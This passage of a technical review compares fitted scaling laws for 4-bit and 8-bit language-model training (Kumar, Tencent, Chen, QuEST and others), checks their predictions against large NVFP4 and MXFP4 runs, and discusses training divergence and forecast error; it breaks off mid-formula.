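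Low-precision training protects a model against some of this damage, because its weights have already adapted to rounding. The team combined both effects in one formula, which explained 90 percent of the variation in over a thousand measurements. In a forecast, the post-training term changes the predicted performance of the version that users get, but not the training curve. A developer can avoid most of the post-training damage by rounding to 8 bits.

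### Exponent bits, mantissa bits and blocks

Kumar's law counts bits without regard to what they do. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied it to floating-point runs at the Chinese company Tencent by setting P to the total number of sign, exponent and mantissa bits. The law fitted poorly for the smallest formats, above all for a 3-bit format with one exponent bit and one mantissa bit.

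The Tencent team then built a term of its own from 366 runs, with models of 41 to 679 million parameters and 10 to 100 billion tokens. They varied the exponent bits, the mantissa bits and the block size, and studied the effect of each separately. In every case the penalty rose with D and fell with N, and the fitted exponents came out close to the β and α of the basic law. The team therefore used the same two constants again:

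L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + (D^β/N^α)·log₂G / [c·(X + 0.5)^δ·(M + 0.5)^ν]

X and M are the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits, and G is the block size. The logarithm makes the penalty zero at G = 1, where every number has its own high-precision scale factor. The constants are E = 1.906, A = 69.2, α = 0.2368, B = 68,973, β = 0.5162, c = 11,335, δ = 3.19 and ν = 2.95. Because δ is slightly larger than ν, an exponent bit is worth slightly more than a mantissa bit. Under this law, the best layouts are 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit for 4-bit numbers, 4 and 3 for 8-bit numbers, and 8 and 7 for 16-bit numbers. Chipmakers already use all three formats.

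Moving from the 4-bit layout to the 8-bit one divides the penalty by 80. Shrinking the blocks from 128 numbers to 16 cuts the penalty by 43 percent.

This law also has a critical data size, which here applies during training. The penalty rises as D^β while the data term falls as D^(−β), so the loss is lowest where the two are equal. For a model with a billion parameters, Sun and colleagues put that point at 1,730 trillion tokens at 16 bits, 27 trillion at 8 bits and 0.4 trillion at 4 bits. Their constants reproduce these figures with a block size of 128. With a block size of 16, the 4-bit figure rises to about 0.7 trillion.

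The critical size grows only as N^0.23. For a model of Chinchilla's size at 4-bit precision with blocks of 128, it is about 1.0 trillion tokens, fewer than the 1.4 trillion Chinchilla was trained on. If the formula holds at that scale, a 4-bit Chinchilla would have got worse late in training.

Some features of the design make that extrapolation doubtful. A linear layer has three matrix multiplications, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, each with two inputs. The team tested rounding each of the six inputs, then rounded only the three that did the least harm: the weights in the forward pass, and the weights and activations in the backward pass. Each multiplication therefore still had one high-precision input, so a chip that needs both inputs in 4 bits would not speed up such a run. The rounding was again simulated. In the list of runs for the smallest model, blocks of 32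 to 512 numbers appear only with the 3-bit format, so the effect of block size in 4 bits is inferred from a coarser format. The description of the experiments mentions two validation runs with 1.2 billion parameters, while the results section also reports accurate predictions for models with 7 and 70 billion.

### A penalty fitted directly

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, objected to Kumar's form for a different reason. It treats rounding only as a reduction in N, so the penalty for a model of a given size doesn't depend on how long it is trained. But they found that increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion tokens raised the 4-bit penalty by 22 percent on average, and increasing the model size from 74 to 594 million parameters lowered it by 34 percent.

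The team, at the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, left the basic law alone and fitted the difference in loss between a 4-bit run and its 16-bit twin:

penalty = 0.1582·D^0.0745·(log₂G)^0.7779 / N^0.2186

They trained 268 low-precision models and based the formula on the 80 runs with both weights and activations in 4 bits, with block sizes from 32 numbers up to a whole row or column. For the basic law, they obtained E = 1.928, A = 237.7, B = 596.2 and α = β = 0.3022, using 16-bit models with up to 12.7 billion parameters. The predictions were accurate for the largest low-precision models in the test, which had 973 million parameters and were trained on 100 and 200 billion tokens.

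The formula's predictions of the penalty were off by 4.7 percent on average, compared with 8.5 percent for an effective-parameter law, even with separate constants for every block size. When only the weights were in 4 bits, the errors were 5.2 and 19.3 percent, respectively. Chen and colleagues did not run the same comparison against the Tencent law, which already included both D and block size.

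The remaining runs rounded only the weights or only the activations. The two separate penalties add up to slightly more than the penalty for rounding both. Rounding the activations does more harm, and its effect depends strongly on block size, as expected if outliers are the cause. Most of the outliers are in the input to a single layer in each block of the network. Keeping that input in 8 bits cut the total penalty by 20.5 percent with a block size of 32 and by 42.9 percent with a block size of 256. The weight penalty is smaller but grows faster with training, as D^0.161 compared with D^0.033 for activations, so rounding the weights should matter more in very long runs.

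These experiments used integer formats, although 4-bit floating point gave nearly the same loss when blocks were small. They left the backward pass in high precision, so they do not test fully 4-bit training, which Chen and colleagues call an open challenge.

### Does the best precision depend on the budget?

If training compute is proportional to P, the best precision under Kumar's law is the same for every budget, unless the developer has fixed the model size in advance. A budget of C allows N·D = 16C/(6P), and N enters the loss only through the effective parameter count, fN. The developer therefore maximizes f·N·D by maximizing f(P)/P, which does not depend on C. When the model size is fixed, for instance in a family of models trained on similar data, extra bits are the only way to add effective parameters, and the best precision rises with the logarithm of the budget.

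The Tencent law can also be written with an effective parameter count, but in that version f falls as D grows:

f = [1 + D^β·log₂G/(A·c′·P^(δ+ν))]^(−1/α)

Here c′ combines c, δ and ν. Longer training makes each bit more valuable, so the best precision rises with the budget, but very slowly, as C^0.026. With blocks of 128, the constants give an optimum of 4.2 bits at 10^21 operations, 4.9 at Gopher's budget, 5.6 at 10^26 and 7.6 at 10^31. Sun and colleagues summarize this as a range of 4 to 8 bits. Kumar's optimum is also in that range, but the two laws differ by more than one bit at the budgets of today's largest runs.

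The difference affects a forecast mainly at the point where a developer would switch formats. Under Kumar's law, developers pick a format once and keep it, whereas under the Tencent law, 4-bit training is close to the best choice for small runs but becomes a worse choice as budgets grow. A speed gain measured on small models would then partly disappear at larger budgets.

*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the best precision rises with the budget. The paper presents this as a departure from earlier precision laws, but its comparison of those laws omits the Tencent one.

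### Better quantizers favour fewer bits

The best precision is less certain than either formula suggests, because it depends on how well the quantizer works. In *QuEST*, Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a more careful quantizer to train models with 30 to 800 million parameters, mostly on 100 tokens per parameter. Their method first multiplies each array by a Hadamard matrix, a fixed pattern of plus and minus ones that spreads an outlier over many numbers. It then picks the scale factor that minimizes the rounding error for a bell-shaped distribution. During the backward pass, it ignores the gradient for numbers that rounding has moved too far.

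Panferov and colleagues fitted a separate multiplier f for each number of bits P, without assuming a curve to connect them. The table lists these multipliers beside Kumar's. The "value" columns show f times 16/P, which is the effective computation per unit of cost if cost is proportional to bits.

| Bits | f, Kumar | Value, Kumar | f, QuEST | Value, QuEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | 0.16 | 1.28 |
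| 3 | – | – | 0.43 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 2.80 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.66 | 1.02 | 2.04 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the better quantizer, the optimum among these formats moves from 8 bits to 4. At 4 bits, the value per unit of cost differs between the two quantizers by a factor of 3.7. If that factor carried over to training costs, it would shift every date in a forecast with fourfold yearly growth by about 11 months. It may not, because QuEST keeps the backward pass in 16 bits and uses the ratio f/P to compare the cost of running finished models.

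Chen and colleagues attribute Kumar's high optimum mainly to the use of a single scale factor for a whole array of activations. In their own 4-bit test, on a model with 145 million parameters, that choice alone raised the loss by 0.24 nats, several times the increase with small blocks. The coarse scaling probably explains much of the high optimum, but Kumar's team had run a related check and found activations more sensitive than weights even when both had equally fine scale factors.

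When Panferov and colleagues removed the Hadamard step, training stayed stable and 4 bits remained the best choice, though the loss was higher. They conclude that the step improves the coefficients and leaves the scaling law unchanged, but their fit could hardly have shown otherwise, because it assumes that f does not change with N or D. Chen's fit lets the exponents vary, and putting the troublesome layer input in 8 bits changes the exponent of N from 0.219 to 0.264 and that of D from 0.075 to 0.096. A training recipe can therefore affect both the size of the penalty and how fast it changes with scale.

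In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) lowered the precision of the weights only, to as little as 1 bit. They compared evenly spaced rounding levels with levels placed by k-means clustering, an algorithm that puts them where most of the weights are. Their models had 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters, more than in any of the three original fits, and were trained on up to 50 billion tokens. Kumar's formula fitted both quantizers well, with γ_w = 3.71 for the even levels and 3.32 for k-means. A smaller γ means the model needs fewer bits to reach a given effective size.

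The team then used the fitted law to find the best use of a fixed amount of memory, which was the most parameters at the fewest bits each. When only one part is rounded, the formula gives this result for every positive γ, because the effective size per bit of memory is (1 − e^(−P/γ))/P, which falls as P rises. An intermediate precision can be optimal only if several such factors multiply, as they do when activations and the cache are also rounded, or if the factor contains an offset like Kumar's.

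The better evidence comes from three larger models that take up about the same memory: 4 billion parameters in 16 bits, 12 billion in 4 bits and 31 billion in 1 bit. Both low-bit models beat the 16-bit one on all twelve of the team's task benchmarks. However, the comparison doesn't control for training compute. On the same amount of text, the 31-billion-parameter model takes nearly eight times as many operations to train as the 4-billion-parameter one.

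### Does the penalty grow or shrink with scale?

At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, each penalty varies as a power of N. Under Kumar's law, it shrinks as N^(−0.50), the same rate as the size term. Under Chen's it shrinks as N^(−0.14), and under Tencent's it grows as N^0.28. The table gives the 4-bit penalty under Chen's and Tencent's laws for blocks of 128, and the effective fraction of parameters it implies.

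| Parameters | Penalty, Sun (nats) | f, Sun | Penalty, Chen (nats) | f, Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.008 | 0.96 | 0.063 | 0.80 |
| 1 billion | 0.015 | 0.88 | 0.045 | 0.73 |
| 70 billion | 0.050 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 0.55 |
| 1 trillion | 0.106 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.42 |

Kumar's law is the only one in which low precision shifts the curve of loss against computation by a fixed factor, which is harmless. Under Chen's law, the penalty shrinks more slowly than the rest of the removable loss, so f declines and the curve gradually flattens. Under the Tencent law, the loss of a 4-bit model eventually starts to rise if the amount of text grows in proportion to model size. A developer could prevent the rise by giving larger models relatively little text, but the exponent for computation would then fall from its high-precision value of 0.162 towards 0.096.

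The critical data sizes differ even more. With Chen's constants, the critical size for a 4-bit model with a billion parameters and blocks of 128 is about 385 trillion tokens, nearly a thousand times the Tencent figure of 0.4 trillion. Chen and colleagues expect that within any realistic training run, more text will keep lowering the 4-bit model's loss, while the gap between it and the same model at 16 bits widens.

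Much of the conflict comes from one modelling choice. Sun and colleagues gave the penalty the same exponents as the basic law, which leaves two fewer constants to fit but ties the penalty to a β of 0.52. Any error in the estimate of how fast extra text helps therefore becomes an error in how fast the penalty grows with D. Chen and colleagues left the exponents free and found a much weaker dependence on D. The two teams also rounded different parts of the model, but this seems unlikely to account for the whole gap, because the penalty grew as D^0.16 even in Chen's runs with only the weights rounded.

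Measurements by Kim and colleagues at Seoul National University and Amazon allow a rough check. They trained a model with 430 million parameters on 12.8 billion tokens, with the forward pass in NVFP4 and the backward pass in 16 bits, and found a penalty of 0.030 nats. Chen's formula, extended to blocks of 16, gives 0.034. The Tencent formula gives 0.009, but a lower figure is expected because Tencent's design left forward activations in high precision. Kim's result supports the size of Chen's penalty for small models but does not test its trend. Kim's team also measured the backward pass, which Kumar and Chen had left out. Rounding only the backward pass raised the loss by 0.3 to 0.7 percent, compared with 0.9 percent for the forward pass alone and 1.1 percent for the best combination of both.

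Their own law suggests yet another trend. It takes the coupled form of Videau and colleagues and adds constants that no amount of scale removes:

L = E + ε_f + ε_b + [A/(f_N·N)^α + B/(f_D·D)^β]^k

Rounding in the forward pass reduces the effective size of the model, rounding in the backward pass reduces the effective amount of text, and each also leaves a permanent error, ε_f or ε_b. A toy example from the paper shows where such an error can come from. A model with one weight θ and the loss (θ − 1/4)² rounds θ to a whole number before using it. The lowest loss it can reach is 1/16, when the rounded weight is 0. But at 0 the gradient pushes θ up until it rounds to 1, and the next step pushes it back down. The model uses 1 on every fourth step, so its average loss is 3/16, and smaller steps do not reduce it.

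Kim and colleagues fitted the law to 375 results from models with 280 to 910 million parameters and also tested it on another team's published runs. For larger models and longer runs than those in the fit, the law's mean squared error was up to 11 times lower than that of existing laws. Models this small are a weak basis for estimating a constant floor, because the ordinary terms still make up a large part of their loss and a slowly shrinking penalty would look much the same as a constant one.

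None of these studies fitted its law to low-precision models with more than 4 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, Sun's and Chen's curves cross at about 13 billion parameters, and they separate sooner in longer runs. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens with blocks of 16, Sun's formula gives a penalty of 0.040 nats and Chen's gives 0.025. Runs of that size now exist, including those with 8 and 30 billion parameters in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026).

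## Large 4-bit training runs as tests of the fitted terms

Since September 2025, developers have published 4-bit training runs far larger than the experiments behind the fitted laws. In several cases the developer also trained the same model on the same text in 8 or 16 bits, so the gap between the two losses measures the precision penalty directly. The laws of Kumar, Chen and the Tencent team all come from models with fewer than 700 million parameters. The Tencent law clearly fails when extended to the large runs. The other two come closer, but the large runs differ from one another in ways that none of the three laws includes.

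### A 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes a 12-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained in 4 bits on 10 trillion tokens. Training took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, a quarter more than Gopher. Only 6 of the model's 62 blocks use attention. Another 28 are ordinary feed-forward blocks, and 28 are Mamba-2 blocks, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. NVIDIA also trained a matching model in 8 bits.

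The learning rate stayed constant for the first 8 trillion tokens, and the 4-bit model's validation loss stayed less than 1 percent above the twin's. The team then lowered the learning rate over the last 2 trillion tokens, and the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5 percent. A gap measured partway through such a run therefore understates the final one. The gap plausibly widened because smaller steps let the twin make fine adjustments that 4-bit rounding erases.

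The run's software rounded the numbers to NVFP4 and then multiplied them in 16 bits, as NVIDIA (2025) explained in a later white paper on its Nemotron 3 models. The run therefore tests the accuracy of the format but not the speed of 4-bit training.

Because training diverges when every linear layer is simply rounded to NVFP4, the engineers' recipe adds four ingredients.

The first technique is to keep some layers in 16 bits, here the first two blocks and the last eight. Tests on a model with 1.2 billion parameters showed that the last layers most need the higher precision. Training was stable with the last four blocks in 16 bits, but not with the first four in 16 bits instead. The last layers also had the largest rounding errors in their weight gradients.

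The second is a Hadamard transform, which spreads out outliers as it does in QuEST. NVIDIA's version randomly flips the signs of some numbers, then mixes the numbers in groups of 16. Applying the transform H to both inputs of a multiplication leaves the product unchanged in exact arithmetic, because (AH)(HᵀB) = AB. NVIDIA uses it only in the multiplication that computes weight gradients. Using it in the other two multiplications made the 1.2-billion-parameter model worse.

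The third ingredient in NVIDIA's recipe is a single scale factor for each 16 by 16 square of weights. The backward pass transposes the weight matrix, so ordinary blocks that run along the rows in one pass run along the columns in the other. The same weight can then round to two different values, and the gradient is computed for a slightly different function from the one used in the forward pass. Using one scale factor per square gives each weight the same rounded value in both passes. The squares are coarser than ordinary NVFP4 blocks, but the consistency matters more than the lost detail.

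The fourth is stochastic rounding of the gradients. Suppose a scaled gradient is 2.4 and the nearest representable values are 2 and 3. Ordinary rounding always gives 2, but stochastic rounding gives 3 40 percent of the time and 2 otherwise, so the average is correct and the errors largely cancel over many steps. For weights and activations, the added noise does more harm than good, and it caused the smaller model to diverge.

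The engineers tested the ingredients at full scale by removing them one at a time from the 12-billion-parameter model at 3.43 trillion tokens. Each removal increased the loss, although training stayed stable with only the last four blocks in 16 bits.

Some of these choices would have looked pointless in a small experiment. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the loss barely depended on whether the transform mixed 2 numbers or 128, or on whether the signs were random. In the larger model, mixing only 4 numbers raised the loss, and so did leaving out the random signs. The experiments used to fit the laws involved still smaller models, so they could easily have missed such effects.

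The engineers also found that switching the whole model to 16 bits at 8.2 trillion tokens, shortly after the learning rate began to fall, made its loss match the twin's. Switching only the forward pass reduced the gap from 1.5 to 0.5 percent, with about 6 percent of the run's total computation in high precision. A law with a single value of P for the whole run cannot represent a change in precision during training.

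### What the three laws predict

None of the three teams published a prediction for this run. The predictions here are a new calculation from their published constants, with N = 1.2 × 10^10, D = 10^13 and a block size of 16.

In the law from *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training*, the factor D^β/N^α is about 21,100, log₂G is 4, and the denominator for a format with 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit is about 700,000. The penalty is therefore

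21,100 × 4 / 700,000 ≈ 0.12 nats

The same law gives a high-precision loss of 2.20 nats, so the predicted gap is 5.5 percent. If the law held at this scale, the 4-bit loss would have reached its lowest point at the critical data size of 1.2 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the way through training, and then risen by 0.05 nats.

With the constants from Chen and colleagues, the penalty is 0.027 nats on a loss of 2.21, or 1.2 percent.

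NVIDIA kept the attention calculations in high precision, so the calculation for Kumar and colleagues assumes that only weights and activations are at 4 bits. The constants and offsets in the paper's appendix then give an effective fraction f of 0.23, which corresponds to a penalty of 0.046 nats on a loss of 2.81, or 1.6 percent. Without the offsets, the penalty would be only 0.010 nats.

NVIDIA's comparison of the two 4-bit formats on a model with 8 billion parameters provides two more tests, this time against a 16-bit twin.

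| Run | Measured gap | Tencent law | Chen's law | Kumar's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens, NVFP4 | about 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens, MXFP4 | about 2.5% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 12 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens, NVFP4 | just over 1.5% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

The Tencent law predicts the penalty well at 1 trillion tokens and badly at 10 trillion, so its main error is in how fast the penalty grows with data. Its prediction triples between the two NVFP4 runs, while the measured gap hardly changes. The two runs also differ in size and baseline, so they can't determine an exponent, but they suggest that the penalty grows more slowly than D^0.1. The exponent for D is 0.07 in Chen's law and 0.52 in the Tencent law.

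Finished runs that differ mainly in length are a better test of the critical data size. NVIDIA's engineers trained the 8-billion-parameter MXFP4 model on between 1 and 1.5 trillion tokens to find out how much extra text MXFP4 needs to match NVFP4. Extending the training from 1 to 1.36 trillion tokens lowered the loss by about 1 percent. The Tencent law predicts a very slight rise, because it puts the critical size for that model, with blocks of 32, at 0.88 trillion tokens. Chen's law predicts a fall of about half a percent.

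Kumar's law comes closest on the largest run, but this is weak support for it. Its floor of 2.76 nats is higher than the entire loss the other two laws predict, which makes its penalty of 0.046 nats a smaller percentage of the total. The same penalty would be 2.1 percent of a loss of 2.2. The law may also come close because two errors cancel. Kumar's team used a coarse quantizer, which makes f too low for a modern recipe, but their fitted size term shrinks quickly, so a low f adds little loss in a large model.

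### How fair the comparison is

The large runs differ from the fitted experiments in many ways. NVIDIA rounded both inputs of all three multiplications in a linear layer, whereas the Tencent team rounded only the three inputs that did the least harm, and Chen's and Kumar's teams left the backward pass in high precision. That difference alone should make the measured gaps larger than all three predictions. But NVIDIA also kept some layers in 16 bits and used a Hadamard transform and stochastic rounding, which should make the gaps smaller.

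These differences do not explain why the Tencent law overpredicts the gap. If the penalty were proportional to the share of linear layers in 4 bits (84 percent), the law would still predict 0.10 nats, about three times the measured gap. The 8-bit twin does not explain the discrepancy either, because the law predicts a penalty of only 0.003 nats for it. The remaining recipe differences would have to remove two thirds of the penalty at 10 trillion tokens but very little at 1 trillion.

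The predictions from Chen's law are too low for all three runs. Rounding in the backward pass probably explains part of this, since Kim and colleagues found that it increases the loss. Applying the law also required extrapolating to blocks of fewer than 32 numbers, the smallest size in Chen's experiments.

Other differences have effects whose direction is hard to guess. The laws describe plain transformers, while NVIDIA's models are mostly Mamba-2 and feed-forward blocks. NVIDIA also changed the mix of training text twice during the long run. The text affects the conversion between nats and percentages, because a gap of 1.5 percent is fewer nats on text that is easier to predict.

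MXFP4's gap was 1.7 times NVFP4's. From the difference in block size alone, the Tencent law predicts a ratio of 1.25 and Chen's law a ratio of 1.19, while Kumar's law does not distinguish between the formats. None of the three accounts for MXFP4's restriction to power-of-two scale factors, which NVIDIA rounds up so that no number exceeds the largest representable value. If the largest number in a block is slightly above 3, for example, the ideal factor is slightly above 0.5, but the next power of two is 1. After scaling, the largest number is still about 3, so the block never uses the values 4 and 6. NVFP4's finer scale factors come much closer to the ideal.

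### Does the gap shrink as models grow?

Nemotron 3 is a family of mixture-of-experts models, and NVIDIA is training the two larger ones in NVFP4 with real 4-bit multiplication. The white paper reports stable training for up to 25 trillion tokens. It also reports that the gap between 4-bit and 16-bit training was less than 1 percent for Nano, which uses about 3 billion parameters per token, and less than 0.6 percent for a model that uses 8 billion. NVIDIA says this agrees with Chen's finding that larger models lose less.

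These results are consistent with Chen's exponent in that the penalty shrinks as models grow, but how much it shrinks is harder to check. For 2.5 times as many parameters, the exponent implies a penalty 18 percent smaller, while the two upper limits suggest a drop of around 40 percent. It is also unclear which parameters to count. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* applied one recipe to a dense model with 8 billion parameters and to Nano, which has 31.6 billion in total but uses fewer than 8 billion for each token. The dense model finished with a gap of just under 1.2 percent and Nano with just under 0.81 percent, about a third smaller. Chen's exponent predicts that Nano's gap should be about 26 percent smaller if all parameters count, but larger than the dense model's if only those used for each token count. The two models were trained on different text, so this comparison is only weak evidence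 for counting all parameters.

NVIDIA also had to keep more of these models in high precision. Besides the last 15 percent of the network, the attention projections stay in 16 bits. The output layers of the Mamba-2 blocks use 8 bits, because rounding them to NVFP4 set as many as 40 percent of the values in Nano to zero. A smaller gap at the larger size therefore applies to this mixture of formats, and a developer who rounded everything to NVFP4 might not see it.

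*Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a second set of sizes. The team at the Chinese company Ant Group traced part of the 4-bit penalty to the uneven spacing of the values in E2M1, the number format inside both NVFP4 and MXFP4. The neighbours of 2 are 1.5 and 3, so everything between 1.75 and 2.5 rounds to 2. If numbers are spread evenly over that interval, rounding lowers them by 0.125 on average, because more of the interval lies above 2 than below it. The same happens around 4, where the average drop is 0.25.

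This error always shrinks the signal, so it builds up, while random errors tend to cancel. If each of K multiplications scales the signal by 1 − δ, the total factor is (1 − δ)^K, or about e^(−Kδ). With δ at 0.1 percent, a hundred multiplications in a row would remove almost 10 percent of the signal. The Hadamard transform makes the problem worse because it moves numbers away from the extremes and into the range where the spacing changes.

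Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced E2M1 with a format that has evenly spaced values (1 exponent bit and 2 mantissa bits). This let them use the Hadamard transform in all three multiplications. They compared the new recipe, UFP4, with a carefully tuned E2M1 recipe, and measured both against 16-bit training.

| Model | Gap with E2M1 | Gap with UFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, dense | 1.26% | 0.97% |
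| 7.9 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.36% | 1.85% |
| 124 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 1.73% | 1.39% |

The even spacing and the wider use of the transform together reduce the gap by 20 to 23 percent. The Tencent law instead predicts that moving one bit from the exponent to the mantissa would raise the penalty by about 13 percent, because in that law an exponent bit lowers the penalty slightly more than a mantissa bit does.

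Measurements on single arrays show how both results can be right. Zhao and colleagues measured the ratio of signal to rounding error, in decibels (higher is better), for one layer input with many outliers. Without the transform, E2M1 scored higher, at 21.9 against 19.9 for the even format. With the transform, the even format scored higher, at 23.2 against 20.0. The relative value of an exponent bit and a mantissa bit therefore depends on what the recipe does to the numbers before rounding, and a law fitted without the transform has the wrong sign for a recipe that uses it.

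The team fitted scaling curves to both recipes, using models with 10 to 324 million parameters, and found that the gap to 16-bit training falls as computation grows. The three large models show no clear trend with size, since the smallest has the smallest gap. Between the two mixture-of-experts models, the gap falls by about a quarter for almost 16 times as many parameters, while Chen's exponent would give a fall of about 45 percent.

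Together, the large runs suggest that the penalty is unlikely to grow steeply with scale. It may decline slowly or stay at a roughly constant percentage, but the architectures differ too much to tell which.

### Ten recipes for the same model

Differences between recipes are easier to see when everything else is equal. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens, both in 16 bits and with ten 4-bit recipes. The table lists seven of these recipes. The training gap compares the last recorded losses, and the validation gap compares losses on a fixed set of 6.3 million tokens. Speed is relative to 16-bit training on the same chip type, NVIDIA's GB200.

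| Recipe | Training gap | Validation gap | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, NVIDIA's software, last four blocks in 16 bits | 0.87% | 0.30% | 1.44 |
| NVFP4, NVIDIA's software, all blocks | 1.34% | 0.42% | 1.47 |
| MXFP4 with Hadamard transform | 2.11% | −0.30% | 1.98 |
| NVFP4 with locally computed scale factors | 2.24% | 1.24% | 1.77 |
| NVFP4, Hu's software | 2.69% | 1.31% | 1.73 |
| Mixed formats with Hadamard transform | 4.00% | 1.38% | 1.87 |
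| MXFP4 without Hadamard transform | 6.53% | 6.70% | 2.01 |

For this model size and amount of text, Chen's law predicts a gap of 0.9 percent for NVFP4 and 1.1 percent for MXFP4, while the Tencent law predicts 0.7 and 0.8 percent. Chen's prediction of 0.9 percent is close to the best recipe's measured gap, but the measured gaps for pure NVFP4 recipes run up to 2.88 percent. A formula that uses only N, D, the number of bits and the block size must predict the same gap for all of these recipes. The two MXFP4 recipes even use the same block size, number format and rounding rule, yet one has three times the training gap of the other.

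The exact order of the recipes is not very reliable, because Hu ran each one only once and the training gaps come from a single batch of text. One 4-bit model even had a slightly lower validation loss than the 16-bit model. Hu also kept the learning rate constant to the end, whereas NVIDIA's gaps widened when the learning rate fell. But both measures leave little doubt about the MXFP4 recipe without the transform, and a factor of three is much larger than the noise suggested by the two measures' disagreements on the other recipes.

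The speeds determine how many operations a developer gets for the money. A GB200 multiplies 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones, yet the recipes trained only 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Before each multiplication, the chip has to find scale factors, pack the rounded numbers and arrange them for the forward and backward passes. Attention and the output layer still run in 16 bits. If two thirds of the original running time speeds up fourfold and the rest stays the same, the whole run takes

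1/3 + (2/3)/4 = 1/2

of the original time. With the GB300's sixfold speed-up, the same calculation gives an overall gain of 2.25. The newer chip's advantage of 50 percent in peak speed shrinks to 12.5 percent. A forecast that uses peak speeds, or assumes that cost is proportional to the number of bits, will overstate what 4-bit training saves.

The two formats have the same peak speed but also differ in actual speed because of how their scale factors are computed. NVFP4 needs a scale factor for the whole array, so the chip has to find the largest number in the array before it can finish rounding any of it. An MXFP4 scale factor depends on only 32 numbers. In Hu's own software, MXFP4 without the transform ran 17 percent faster than NVFP4, so NVIDIA's finding that MXFP4 needs 36 percent more text doesn't quite mean a 36 percent higher cost. Hu's comparison changes batch sizes, software and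 memory settings at once, so its ratios apply to complete set-ups and not to the formats in general.

### A run that diverged after 300 billion tokens

The gaps reported so far all come from completed runs, but *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* also includes a run that did not finish. Researchers from NVIDIA, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat combined the best parts of several recipes into one they call Mosaic. It uses Hadamard transforms in both backward multiplications, chooses scale factors with Cook's method, and replaces stochastic rounding of gradients with a less noisy technique that also keeps the average correct. With the last 15 percent of the network in 16 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model trained normally for 1 trillion tokens and finished with the gap of just under 1.2 percent mentioned above. The gap with NVIDIA's original recipe was 0.24 percentage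 points larger. With all layers in NVFP4, the Mosaic run diverged after more than 300 billion tokens.

Earlier work had shown that a close variant of the recipe converges in small models without any high-precision layers. The longest runs in the Tencent and Chen fits used 100 billion tokens, and Chen's team tested its law at up to 200 billion. Even Hu's 8-billion-parameter runs, most of which used 4 bits in every block, stopped at 160 billion. All of these experiments ended before the point where this model failed, though nobody knows whether the other models would have failed there too.

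Neither Chen's law nor the Tencent law could have predicted a sudden failure, because neither formula can produce one, whatever its fitted constants. In Chen's law, the penalty rises smoothly, by 8.5 percent as the training text grows from 100 to 300 billion tokens. The Tencent law has a turning point, but for this model it lies at about 1.1 trillion tokens, and the loss rises very slowly beyond it.

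The data have the same limitation, because researchers fit these laws to the final losses of completed runs, and a run that diverges has no meaningful final loss. Kumar and colleagues found that training with 3-bit activations or a 3-bit cache often diverged, and they left those runs out. That is sensible for fitting a curve, but the fitted penalty applies only when training stays stable, and the fit doesn't show how often it will.

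An instability can grow for many steps while the loss curve stays smooth. Suppose, for example, that an error inside the model starts at one millionth, grows by 1 percent with every step, and adds its square to the loss. After 1,000 steps the error is 0.02 and adds 0.0004 nats, far too little to notice. After 1,500 steps it is 3 and adds 9 nats. A curve could fit the first 1,000 steps very well and still not predict the failure. Those steps would look almost the same if the error shrank by 1 percent per step instead. The cause of the real divergence is unknown. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* suggests that some layers need values that 4 bits cannot represent, which better rounding would not fix.

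More flexible formulas would not solve this. The smoothly broken curves of Caballero and colleagues can bend, but fitting the bend's location requires measurements close to it. With all layers in NVFP4, the larger model, Nano, had a gap to 16-bit training that kept growing under every recipe the team tried. A careful developer might have suspected trouble from this, but could not have used it to predict whether or when training would fail.

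Short runs also predicted poorly which recipe would be best. On Nano, the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and the weaker recipes often led at first. The team attributes the early order to the random signs in the Hadamard transforms, noise and differences in how quickly the recipes converge. The differences were clear by 1 trillion tokens. Mosaic's gap was 0.36 percentage points smaller than that of NVIDIA's original recipe, while three repeated runs of the original differed by at most 0.06 percent in training loss. Hu's comparison stopped at 160 billion tokens, at about the stage where Nano's ranking was still changing.

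Small experiments can therefore reveal a recipe that fails quickly and estimate the penalty of one that remains stable. A forecast based on them must still assume that the recipe will remain stable over trillions of tokens, which so far only long runs have tested. Developers can make that assumption safer by leaving the sensitive layers in high precision. In Hu's measurements, keeping the last four of 32 blocks in 16 bits slowed training by only 2 percent.

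## How error grows when a fitted law is extrapolated

A low-precision run can stay stable and still end up far from its forecast. The scaling law is fitted to small runs, and errors in those runs cause larger forecast errors the further the law is extrapolated.

### How one mismeasured run moves the forecast

The compute-only law is L − E = K·C^(−κ), where κ is the compute exponent (0.178 with the refitted Chinchilla constants). If the developer already knows the floor E, taking logarithms turns this law into a straight line, with y = ln(L − E) as the height and u = log C as the position. A least-squares fit to n runs passes through their average point (ū, ȳ) and has the slope

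slope = Σ(u_j − ū)·y_j / S, with S = Σ(u_j − ū)²

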